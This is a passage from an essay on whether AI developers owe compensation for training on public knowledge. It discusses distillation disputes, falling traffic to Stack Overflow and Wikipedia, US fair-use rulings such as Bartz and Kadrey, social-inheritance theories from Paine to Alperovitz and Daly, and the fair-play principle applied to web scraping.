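Vincent and Pham don't think people are worse off so far. They argue that developers subsidise access heavily and that the tools probably help more people than the old forums did. But they worry that this could end at any time. A company might drop its $200-a-month plan and sell only $100,000-a-month packages to managers who want to replace their staff. The public would then have lost knowledge that never reached the commons. That loss would be real, but it is hard to call it theft because the programmer chose to use the agent.

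The usual remedies for theft and enclosure also conflict, which is a problem for critics who allege both. The remedy for theft is to strengthen owners' rights, so that developers need a licence for every book. In Boyle's terms, that would be more enclosure. Williams mentions a possible solution, the GNU General Public License, which uses copyright to keep software open. Anyone may change the code, but anyone who distributes the changed version must use the same licence. A similar rule for AI would require developers to share their models. The public would be compensated with access, but contributors might not receive any money.

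### When rivals train on a model's answers

AI developers themselves object when other companies use their work without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly accused Chinese competitors of *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Wright reports that in September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Wright finds it ironic that these complaints come from companies that scraped the web without consent.

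The non-rivalry defence also applies to distillation, since Anthropic still has Claude after Moonshot has copied the model's answers. A developer who uses that defence for its own training can't call distillation theft merely because a rival copied something valuable. Copyright doesn't help such a developer much either, because American courts have held that a work needs a human author.

Developers do have a reply, because breaking an agreement and lying about who you are can be wrong even when the thing obtained is non-rival. Someone who sneaks into a half-empty cinema has cheated, even though he takes nobody's seat. In February 2026, Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method in general, but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It also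 warned that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against misuse.

The reply is reasonable, but it also counts against developers, because many websites have terms that forbid scraping and some developers have ignored them. Terms a customer accepts when opening an account differ legally from terms at the bottom of a page that a crawler never reads, but that difference is a weak basis for a moral distinction. Developers can also say that distillation produces a direct substitute for their product, whereas a language model is not a substitute for a particular novel. That is a fair point, but it makes the wrong depend on market damage, which authors and publishers can also try to prove.

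The enclosure analogy best fits developers' terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models, so explanations that developers collected from open web pages return to the public with a restriction the original pages never had. Imposing this restriction while using other people's work without payment is hypocritical, but it doesn't prove that developers owe compensation, because they could be wrong about the restriction and right about the free use.

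### Harm without removal

An AI developer can leave a site's pages online and still damage the site if people stop visiting. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity there with activity on similar forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Some were in Russian or Chinese, for users with limited access to ChatGPT, and others covered mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the other forums. Posts received about the same scores from voters as before, so the site had not lost only its worst questions. If ChatGPT also drew some people away from the comparison forums, the true effect was larger.

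The decline has since become much steeper. Vincent and Pham cite a fall of about 78 percent in new questions in the year to late 2025. This figure has no comparison group, and Stack Overflow had been shrinking slowly for years before ChatGPT. Not every missing question is a loss, either. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot in ten seconds is better off than someone who waits a day and then has the question marked as a duplicate. But the next person with the same problem loses out, because there is no public answer to find.

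The effects on Wikipedia are smaller. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, a figure that excludes bots posing as people, which it had become better at detecting. It attributed the decline to both AI and social media. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) better isolates the effect of AI by comparing articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that don't. Among newly created, popular articles, the similar ones lost more views and edits after ChatGPT's launch. Wikipedia finds its new editors and donors among its readers, so fewer visits today may mean poorer articles in ten years, though nobody has measured this yet.

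The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15 percent when it did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits that had one. Google tends to show summaries for questions that a sentence or two can answer, so part of the gap would probably exist without them. The publishers' brief also quotes Microsoft's own data showing that its Copilot assistant cut click-throughs to news by up to 94 percent. That figure is the worst case, and the publishers' lawyers chose it. But another Microsoft document in the brief says that the company's AI content strategy has started a "doom loop" that will damage both its own models and the web, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate that.

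Vincent and Pham distinguish two causes that these numbers combine. Chatbots compete for people's attention, as television did, and they also reuse a site's content to answer questions without sending anyone to the site. Only the second involves taking anything. A chatbot trained entirely on manuals its developer had bought would also draw people away from Stack Overflow, though it would probably answer less well. Traffic figures therefore can't show how much of the harm comes from using contributors' work and how much comes from offering a convenient alternative.

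Servers are a simpler case because scraping uses up their capacity, while Wikipedia's text remains available to everyone. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that its bandwidth use for images and video had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated scrapers. Bots made up about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the nearest servers don't store. Donors pay for this. The debt is small compared with the sums Sanders has in mind, but the foundation can measure it and charge for it.

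Many sites have responded by shutting crawlers out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains used in AI training sets, checking robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the crawlers it doesn't want. In one year, new restrictions covered about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and more than 28 percent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but some barriers are harder to get past. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

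These barriers also keep out people who have nothing to do with AI. In August 2025 Reddit blocked the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, from saving most of Reddit's site, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit posts from the archive. Historians and ordinary readers lost a record they used to consult for free. This case comes closest to failing Nozick's condition, although it was Reddit that blocked the archive, not an AI developer, and Reddit had its own reason to do so because it sells access to its users' posts.

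### How American courts have ruled

United States copyright law has a defence called *fair use*, which permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They usually give the most weight to purpose and market effect. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose, as when a reviewer quotes a poem to criticise it.

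In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition with a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use.

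Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were likely to go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

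Anthropic paid this settlement for piracy, after the court had ruled in its favour on training. The settlement therefore doesn't prove that developers must pay for training data, though people often cite it as proof. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought a second-hand copy of each book and scanned it. The $3,000 figure also doesn't measure what a book added to Claude. American law lets a jury award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, whatever the actual loss. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion.

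Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it. But Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren and set out an argument that the authors had barely made. A model can quickly produce endless romance or spy novels, which may flood the market and reduce what human novelists earn, even if none of them copies a sentence from an existing book. He called this *market dilution* and thought that with proper evidence it would often defeat fair use. The authors have since asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

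Market dilution turns "harm without removal" into a copyright claim, but *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that individual rights are a poor fit for such collective harms. A flood of machine-written romances hurts every romance novelist, including those whose books no developer copied. If Meta had left out one novelist's books, there would have been just as many machine-written romances, so she can hardly blame her losses on the copying of her work. A levy shared among all working novelists would address the harm better than her lawsuit could.

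Owners also claim a more direct loss, the licence fee that a developer should have paid. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights-holders, argues that a robust market for training licences already exists. Sag replies that owners can't control markets for transformative uses. This part of the dispute is circular, because a missing fee is a loss only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide.

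The first appellate decision, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), went against Ross, an AI start-up that had built a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the points of law in judges' opinions. Ross's contractors used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 memos for training the search engine. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in September that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's copying was not fair use, because Ross had copied them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

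The ruling may not reach chatbots. Ross's program returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Others think the ruling went too far even for a program like Ross's. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. If a headnote restates a rule of law in almost the only sensible words, copyright in the headnote comes close to ownership of the rule itself.

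A larger case, made up of a dozen or so lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, is still open before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include the New York Times and the Authors Guild. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that both sides had asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The economist Joseph Stiglitz joined one for the plaintiffs. The American Library Association backed OpenAI, as did the United States government, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works.

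The Wikimedia Foundation supported neither side. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) describes its brief, in which the foundation accepts that training ChatGPT was probably fair use. The foundation objects to the chatbot fetching a web page while answering a question and reproducing its content. It wants credit for Wikipedia, the best-known knowledge commons, whose licence requires anyone who reuses its text to credit it. Wikipedia's volunteers may see things differently. Williams is certain that vast numbers of them would consider a fair-use victory for developers unjust.

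### What a win for copyright owners would leave unpaid

If Stein rules against OpenAI on every point and the higher courts agree, developers would have to license copyrighted works or do without them. The Comma models suggest that developers could do without many of these works by training on text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, in which case the people who wrote that text would get nothing.

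The copyright owner's victory in *Ross* was narrow. The start-up had about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, and nobody suggested that it owed anything for them. It lost because it copied 2,243 headnotes. Only the company that employed the headnotes' editors had a claim, even though judges had done the legal reasoning and the editors were told to generally follow the court's language.

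Copyright also does not help many people who did write something original. The *Bartz* settlement covers 482,000 books, although Anthropic downloaded over seven million copies. Many were duplicates, but the settlement also left out books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Forum users often give the forum broad enough permission to sell access to their posts and keep the money. When Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to users' posts, the users had no right to a share.

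Even a licensing system that paid every living author would pay nothing for the work of Clausius or of whoever first worked out long division. Nobody owns that work, so any claim on society's behalf has to rest on something other than ownership.

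## Whether those who profit from inherited knowledge owe society a share

When siblings inherit a house together and one of them rents it out, the others can ask for part of the rent without showing that anyone stole the house or that they helped build it. Some writers have long argued that knowledge is similar. Earlier generations left it to everyone, so people who make money from it owe the other heirs a share. This view, called *social inheritance*, applies to the laws of heat as much as to a novel under copyright.

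### From land to knowledge

The idea that people who profit from a common inheritance owe society a share began with land. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, so owners of farmland owed other people a ground rent. He proposed taxing estates at death to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. The payments would have compensated people for a real loss, because they can't use a field once somebody else has fenced it.

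Paine distinguished natural property, such as earth, air and water, from "artificial or acquired property", which people create. He wrote that equality in artificial property was impossible because people never contribute to it equally. Knowledge is artificial in this sense. But Paine also argued that a man alone on an island can't become rich, so whatever he accumulates beyond the work of his own hands comes from living in society, and he owes part of it back. This argument extends to knowledge much more easily than the argument about fields does.

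Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) gives a figure for society's contribution to what workers produce. Its hero, Julian West, falls asleep in Boston in 1887 and wakes in 2000, when everyone receives an equal income, including people too ill to work. West takes this for charity, but his host, Dr Leete, replies that workers in West's day relied on inherited knowledge and machinery, which outweighed their own contribution to what they produced by "nine parts to one". Leete says the sick and disabled were joint heirs to that inheritance, so giving them only crusts was robbery. Bellamy did not explain how he arrived at the ratio, but better-qualified writers have since reached similar figures.

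Léon Bourgeois, briefly prime minister of France, gave the debt a legal form in *Solidarité* (1896). Everyone is born a debtor, he argued, because our food, language and tools all depend on other people's past work. Since nobody agrees to this debt, he borrowed the idea of a quasi-contract, an obligation that arises without an agreement. For example, if your neighbour repairs your roof in a storm while you are away, you may owe him the cost. Most of the creditors are dead, so Bourgeois argued people should pay the debt to those who come after them. He favoured progressive taxes, free education and social insurance.

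In the 1920s the British engineer C. H. Douglas proposed a national dividend, a cash payment to everyone, employed or not. Economists traditionally named land, labour and capital as the sources of output. Douglas added the "cultural heritage" of tools, methods and knowledge, which he thought mattered most. He argued that this heritage belonged to people as members of a community rather than as workers, so everyone should receive the dividend. He wanted the state to fund it with newly created money, but most economists rejected the monetary theory behind this.

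### Alperovitz and Daly's version

The political economist Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly, of the think tank Demos, made the fullest modern case in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). The title plays on *desert*, the philosophical term for what people deserve because of what they have done. They summarised the book in Dollars & Sense's *The Undeserving Rich*, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Americans produce about fifteen times as much per hour of work as they did in 1870.
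2. They work no harder than people did then, and are no more intelligent.
3. Most of the increase therefore comes from accumulated knowledge.
4. People alive today inherited most of this knowledge and did nothing to earn it.
5. People deserve rewards in proportion to what they contribute.
6. Society created and preserved the knowledge, so society deserves most of what it yields.

They conclude that the country should share its wealth much more equally, and they propose higher taxes on top incomes, large estates and windfall profits. The argument doesn't depend on a claim of theft, although Alperovitz calls the richest 1 percent's capture of knowledge the biggest "theft" of all in *How the 99 Percent Really Lost Out*.

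An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that inventors add something of their own. Alperovitz and Daly answer that somebody else would usually have added it soon afterwards. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In an interview with Lardner, also titled *Unjust Deserts*, Daly said that we would still have had the personal computer revolution without Bill Gates, but that we would be counting on our fingers without the knowledge he built on, which goes back to arithmetic.

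This comparison is unfair to Gates, because Daly removes one living person in one case and everything anyone ever learned in the other. Removing one dead person would make as little difference as removing Gates. Without Newton, we would still have calculus, since Leibniz found it too. But removing every living programmer would leave us with very little new software. Simultaneous invention weakens an inventor's claim to a fortune, but it weakens the claims of dead inventors just as much.

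### What the 90 percent figures measure

The main evidence that growth comes from knowledge is *growth accounting*, a method for dividing economic growth among its sources. Robert Solow published the best-known version in 1957. As Crafts (2008), in *Solow and Growth Accounting*, sets it out, output (Y) depends on capital such as machines and buildings (K), labour (L) and a multiplier (A):

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

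Economists usually set α equal to capital's share of national income, between 0.3 and 0.4. The growth of output per hour then has two parts:

growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

Economists cannot observe A, the productivity term, directly. They measure everything else that contributes to growth and attribute what is left to A, which is why they call it the residual. Suppose output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, capital per hour grows by 1 percent, and α, capital's share of income, is one-third. Capital accounts for 0.33 percentage points of the growth, and the residual is the other 1.67 points, or 83 percent of the total. Solow's residual for the United States between 1909 and 1949 was seven-eighths of the growth in output per hour, which is the source of Alperovitz and Daly's figure of 88 percent.

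Writers who cite Solow's result sometimes misdescribe it. Alperovitz and Daly (2009), in *Justice and Injustice*, write that capital and extra labour together explained less than 13 percent of growth. But Solow was explaining growth in output *per hour*, which leaves out the effect of working more hours, so his result can't show that labour contributed little. The 88 percent he attributed to technical change is also a share of growth, not of income. Output per hour roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949. By Solow's method, if technology had stayed at its 1909 level, output per hour in 1949 would have been about 45 percent lower, which is a large effect but only about half of what the 88 percent figure suggests.

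Over longer periods, improvements in technology account for more of today's income. Alperovitz and Daly cite the economist William Baumol, who attributed nearly 90 percent of current GDP to innovation since 1870. However, that figure includes innovations by living people and by engineers whose employers paid them, so not all of it is a free inheritance.

The residual also contains whatever economists have failed to measure. Moses Abramovitz found a similar residual in 1956 and called it a "measure of our ignorance". Crafts describes how later economists reduced it. Edward Denison counted workers' additional schooling as an input, which brought the residual down to a little under half of productivity growth. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches measured capital and schooling more carefully, and cut the residual for 1945 to 1965 from 1.6 percent a year to 0.1 percent. Crafts also reports that a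 residual like Solow's explains at most half of American productivity growth before 1890 and after 1966, though he thinks the estimates for those periods probably understate technical change, partly because official statistics overstated inflation. Knowledge clearly matters a great deal, but the residual depends so heavily on how economists measure machines that it is a poor basis for calculating what anyone owes society.

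Even a perfect measure of A would not identify money that somebody is withholding. In Solow's framework, wages and profits account for all output, so the gains from better technology reach people as higher wages and higher profits. With α at one-third, about two-thirds of the gains go to workers. An American hairdresser earns many times what one earned in 1870, though a haircut takes about as long. Alperovitz told Lardner that workers had recently been losing out, because productivity had risen about 20 percent since 2000 while the median hourly wage had risen only 3 percent. That complaint is serious, but it would be just as serious if all the growth had come from new machines.

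Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI, reached 90 percent by a different route. In *UBI and Flat Tax* (2000), he compared incomes in the richest and poorest countries and attributed most of the difference to "social capital", chiefly stored knowledge. Because he thought this capital belonged to everybody, he saw a moral case for a flat income tax of 90 percent, but he thought 70 percent would be enough in practice. Half of the revenue would pay for all existing government programmes, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30 percent of their income, three times the share that, by his "rough guess", they had really earned. In another passage, which Alperovitz and Daly quote, he allowed that people might have earned as much as a fifth.

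We can learn little from Simon's comparison about the kind of knowledge that goes into AI models. A library in Malawi can hold the same physics books as a library in Boston, and Wikipedia is the same in both places. If published knowledge were enough to make people rich, Malawians would be rich too. Much of the income gap must come from things that are harder to move across borders, such as reliable courts, well-run companies and power grids. Simon himself emphasised organisational and governmental skills. Developers did not get these advantages by copying web pages, though the advantages may be a good reason to pay taxes in the country that provides them.

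### Who the heirs are

Even if nobody deserves the inherited part of their income, it doesn't follow that society deserves it, just as a passerby doesn't deserve a coin merely because the person who found it doesn't. Quillette's *The Culture War Is Coming for Your Genes* (2021) makes this objection about genetic advantages, arguing that people may not deserve their talents, but that alone gives others no claim to what the talents earn.

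Alperovitz and Daly argue that society earned its share by contributing the knowledge. But Watson (2009), reviewing *Unjust Deserts*, points out that the contributors belonged to past society, so present society has no better claim than the people it wants to tax. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, also accuses Alperovitz and Daly of undervaluing individual intellectual work and of confusion about society, rights, causality and gifts. They do weaken their case by repeatedly calling knowledge a "free gift" of the past, since people don't normally pay for gifts.

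Bourgeois has a better answer to the problem of dead creditors, since he would pay their successors. Watson partly agrees. He writes that people are always "paying it forward" and quotes Abraham Lincoln on the duty to hand on what we inherit, but he doesn't think this requires redistributing wealth. If the debt is to later generations, the natural way to pay it is to preserve knowledge, add to it and teach it, as schools and open research do. A dividend to living adults does this only if they spend some of it on those activities.

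Daly also suggested a version of the argument that doesn't require society to deserve anything. No individual created the inheritance, he told Lardner, so nobody deserves to benefit from it more than anyone else. Similarly, when a parent dies without a will, the law often divides the estate equally among the children, regardless of what they did to earn it. Daly's version is probably the most defensible form of the argument, but it treats knowledge as something that heirs have to divide.

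### An inheritance every heir can use in full

Because knowledge is non-rival, each heir can have all of it. If four children inherit their grandmother's soup recipe and one opens a restaurant, the others can still make the soup. They might reasonably hope for a small favor from the owner, but not for a three-quarters share of the restaurant.

Alperovitz and Daly compare income from inherited knowledge to a landlord's rent. In David Ricardo's theory, which they cite, landlords can charge more for fertile fields because fertile land is scarce. But nobody can charge rent on the multiplication table, because everyone has it. When all plumbers know the same physics, competition passes the benefit on to their customers. Shared knowledge therefore can't explain a company's unusually high profits, which must come from something its competitors lack, such as better engineers or more chips.

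Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, considers a similar objection. He treats training data as a digital commons, which AI companies enclose, and imagines a sceptic who compares the data to a stream. A company that builds a hydroelectric plant owns the electricity, but the water is still there for other companies to use. Furendal replies that the data will never again be as easy to use as it was for the first developers, who had abundant human writing, because the web will fill with machine-made text. He cites research suggesting that models trained on such text may deteriorate. That worry looks weaker now, since developers train on large amounts of synthetic text and their models keep improving.

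Furendal's point about timing still has some force, because many websites have blocked crawlers since the first models appeared. A company that copied those sites early has a part of the common inheritance that newcomers can't easily get, and it may earn something like Ricardo's rent on that scarce material. The most direct remedy would be to let newcomers use the copies, as far as copyright allows. This would remove the advantage without requiring any payment.

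Another objection is that taxes already collect society's share. Daly replied to Lardner that taxes cover only "pennies on the dollar" of the value that public institutions add. But most things cost less than they are worth to the people who use them, or nobody would gain from buying them. Taxes pay the teachers who pass on calculus, and little else is needed to preserve it. Simon counted existing government spending towards society's share, and on his figures this spending covers half of the 70 percent tax. The objection is weaker for the owners of AI companies, whose gains are mostly in shares, because the United States generally doesn't tax a rise in the value of shares until their owner sells. This is a reason to tax capital gains differently, but it applies to shareholders in every industry.

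### Why charge AI developers and not everyone else

*Bernie's 50% Solution*, a June 2026 post on the law blog Simple Justice, raises the same problem as the example of the plumber who owes nothing for thermodynamics. It grants that Sanders has a point about companies profiting from humanity's work without paying, but adds that "all of us learn from the collective knowledge of humanity" and asks whether everything we accomplish must therefore benefit humanity too. Every doctor, novelist and firm also draws on that knowledge.

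Alperovitz and Daly accept this. In their view everyone is a social debtor, and rich people owe more because they have received more. They would tax a surgeon with $5 million on the same terms as an AI researcher with $5 million. That is consistent, but it doesn't support a charge on AI companies alone. People who want such a charge have to find a relevant difference between AI companies and others who profit from inherited knowledge. The table compares AI developers with a search engine, a textbook publisher and a self-taught programmer on four possible differences.

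| | Uses a vast amount of material | Makes literal copies | Competes with the people it learns from | Concentrates the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search engine | Yes | Yes | Increasingly, as it answers questions itself | Yes |
| Textbook publisher | No | Mostly no | Yes, with older textbooks | To some extent |
| Self-taught programmer | No | Mostly no | Yes, for jobs | Rarely |

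Using free knowledge on a larger scale can increase a debt for that use, but it can't create one. If a programmer owes nothing for reading one free tutorial, a company owes nothing for using a billion of them. It is coherent to say that the programmer owes a sum too small to be worth collecting, but this assumes that reading the tutorial creates a debt. Scale can, however, make a harmless act harmful, as when a thousand people take the same short cut across a lawn. They owe something for the damage to the lawn, and developers may similarly owe something for overloading Wikipedia's servers.

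Copying distinguishes an AI developer from a programmer who reads and remembers, though search engines have copied the web since the 1990s. But copying matters to the people whose works are copied, not to everyone who inherits the ideas in them. A reader called Mark made a similar distinction in a comment on the Simple Justice post. He thought Sanders was speaking abstractly about humanity's knowledge, while the real problem was the use of people's works without permission or payment. Mark would accept a global tax, but only as a second-best remedy.

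The threat of replacement, which many people find most upsetting about AI, doesn't by itself show that developers owe compensation for using inherited knowledge. A programmer who learns from free forum answers may later compete for jobs with the people who wrote them, but few people would say she has wronged them. A publisher whose new chemistry textbook drives older ones out of print doesn't owe their authors anything either. AI could affect many more occupations at once, perhaps faster than people can retrain, which is a strong reason to help those who lose their work. But they would need the same help if the model had learned only from licensed text. Inherited knowledge also doesn't belong only to people whose jobs are at risk, since a retired farmer is as much an heir to it as an illustrator is.

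Furendal tries to connect the two groups by describing displaced workers as rightful owners of the technology that displaced them. He presents this partly as an attractive political story, writing that it is "politically expedient" to call the payments profit-sharing rather than remedial taxation. The story may well persuade voters, but it doesn't show why displaced workers should own more of the inheritance than the farmer.

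The best reply to the universality objection is that the gains are concentrated. Most self-taught programmers earn ordinary salaries, and much of the value of what they learned goes to employers and customers. Bill Gates, who also largely taught himself to program, inherited the same knowledge but kept far more of the value and became the richest man in the world. This is a reason to tax exceptional profits wherever they arise, including in Google's search business. An AI developer that never made any money would owe nothing on this basis. Simple Justice doubts that AI will be very profitable, although Anthropic's revenue already exceeds its compute costs.

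The four conditions support different payments. Copying may create a debt to authors, replacement is a reason to help displaced workers, and concentration is a reason to tax large profits. A defender of a special charge could say that only AI developers clearly meet all four conditions, which is roughly true, but meeting all four doesn't increase what developers owe to society as heir to its accumulated knowledge.

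### Claims to a dividend, ownership or access

The AI Pledge for Humanity, an online declaration, has more than a thousand signatories, including the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Nobel laureate economist Vernon Smith and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They describe a universal basic income (regular unconditional payments to everyone) as "the rightful dividend from our shared technological inheritance". They also say that each of us has contributed in some way to AI. Inheritance and contribution are different grounds for payment, since a newborn has contributed nothing but is as much an heir as anyone else. The signatories add that a basic income was a good idea long before AI, so its supporters don't really need the inheritance argument. They promise to invest "meaningfully" from their own AI-related earnings but name no amount, which makes the promise more like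 a gift than a debt payment.

Furendal points out that even the algorithms in AI models build on earlier generations' work, and he thinks companies should share the benefits more widely. But he concludes that a basic income or a capital grant might be enough, without changing who owns the companies. He finds the case for collective ownership strongest where private control of AI would concentrate enough economic and political power to threaten democracy.

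In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue for giving society access to AI instead of money. They expect shortages of energy and network capacity to push companies towards restricting free use. They note that patents and copyrights expire because the law treats knowledge as ultimately public, and that public libraries then make it available to people who can't afford to buy it. They think AI trained on public knowledge should be available on similar terms to present and future generations.

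Access suits this kind of inheritance better than cash, because many people can share what a model has learned without dividing it up. Access also fits Bourgeois's idea that we repay the past by passing things on. But each answer uses chips and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. A publisher can charge for a paperback of *Hamlet*, although the play belongs to everyone, because printing it costs money. But nobody has to buy that edition, since any other publisher can print the play. The closest equivalent for AI would be for developers to publish a model's weights after some years, just as copyrights and patents expire, so that anyone with enough computing power could run it.

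## Whether benefits that were freely given create a debt

Most of Wikipedia's editors, unlike Clausius, are alive and still working. They can complain that developers take the results of their work without doing any of it themselves. This complaint is about fairness between people who contribute and people who benefit, so it doesn't depend on who owns knowledge or who inherited it.

### The principle of fair play

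The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the idea in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, he argued, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from everyone who has benefited. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play in 1964. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes Rawls's conditions, which are roughly these:

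1. A scheme of cooperation is just and benefits the people in it.
2. It works only if nearly everyone does their part.
3. Doing one's part takes some sacrifice, or at least limits one's freedom.
4. People who don't do their part can still enjoy the benefits.

Anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme must do their part. Simmons thinks the second condition is unnecessary. He argues that if a community bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, a member who waters his lawn anyway is unfair, even if the pressure would hold with half the lawns watered.

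Nozick rejected the whole principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose your neighbours find a public address system and draw up a list that gives each adult one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days, it's your turn. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, because you might prefer no broadcasts to giving up a day for a year of them. He also argues that people who throw books into your house may not then demand payment.

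Simmons replies that these neighbours force their benefits on people, and that accepting a benefit is different from merely receiving one. He imagines a neighbourhood whose tap water has turned yellow. The residents vote to dig a well, but one of them, Jones, angrily refuses to have anything to do with it. Once the others have dug the well, Jones takes water home from it every night, knowing that nobody will miss it. Simmons concludes that Jones owes his share because he went out of his way to get the water, even though he never agreed to the scheme.

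An AI developer is more like Jones than like the neighbour at the window. It sends out crawlers to find pages, copies them and filters out the ones it doesn't want. Simmons counts a benefit as accepted if someone tries to get it and succeeds, or takes it willingly and knowingly, and a developer does both. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, similarly argues that people take on obligations when they actively pursue goods that a group can withhold from outsiders. He also argues that people owe something for indispensable goods they can't refuse, such as national defence. This claim is controversial, but a case against developers doesn't depend on it.

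Because knowledge is non-rival, developers have a good answer to a charge of theft, which is that the text they used is still there. But this doesn't answer a charge of free riding. *Moral Free Riding* (Cullity, 1995) gives the example of a passenger who rides without a ticket on a bus that relies on people's honesty. She may harm nobody, but the bus runs only because other passengers pay, and she allows herself a privilege that they give up.

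### What Wikipedia's rules require

Wikipedia's readers are expected to give almost nothing in return, whereas every household in Jones's neighbourhood was expected to help pay for the well and every bus passenger is expected to buy a ticket. Only a small minority of readers ever edit an article or give money, and the rest are not generally accused of free riding, because the encyclopedia exists to be read. A developer that uses Wikipedia without contributing is doing what nearly all other readers do.

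The open web as a whole isn't a cooperative scheme. A recipe blog, a table of government statistics and a quarrel on Reddit share no purpose or burden. In *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, Arneson (2011) defends fair play against Nozick but holds that people who don't intend to cooperate create no obligations, even if they happen to benefit others. He adds that a latent intention, one people would form if they understood what they were doing together, may be enough.

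Wikipedia, Linux and some programming forums do qualify. Williams describes them with the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's theory of *peer production*, in which people choose their own tasks and others check the results before adding them to a shared stock. Benkler warned that a commons has to be defended against "defectors", who take its wealth for private gain, and Williams calls AI companies "incomparable defectors". But many of these communities deliberately allow private gain. Wikipedia's licence permits commercial reuse, as Portulans Institute's *What Wikipedia Can Teach Us About Innovation* notes, and companies have sold products built on Linux since the 1990s.

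Developers can still break the rules these communities do have. Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who adapts its text to give credit and release the result under the same licence. Sites can also use robots.txt files to tell crawlers to stay away. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a finding that 30 percent of scrapes violate these instructions. The figure comes from TollBit, which helps websites charge AI companies and so has an interest in the problem, but even half that rate would be a lot of scraping. A developer that ignores these instructions while its competitors obey them is like the passenger without a ticket. Fair play requires it to follow the rules and perhaps to make up for having broken them, but not to give the rule-makers a share of its profits.

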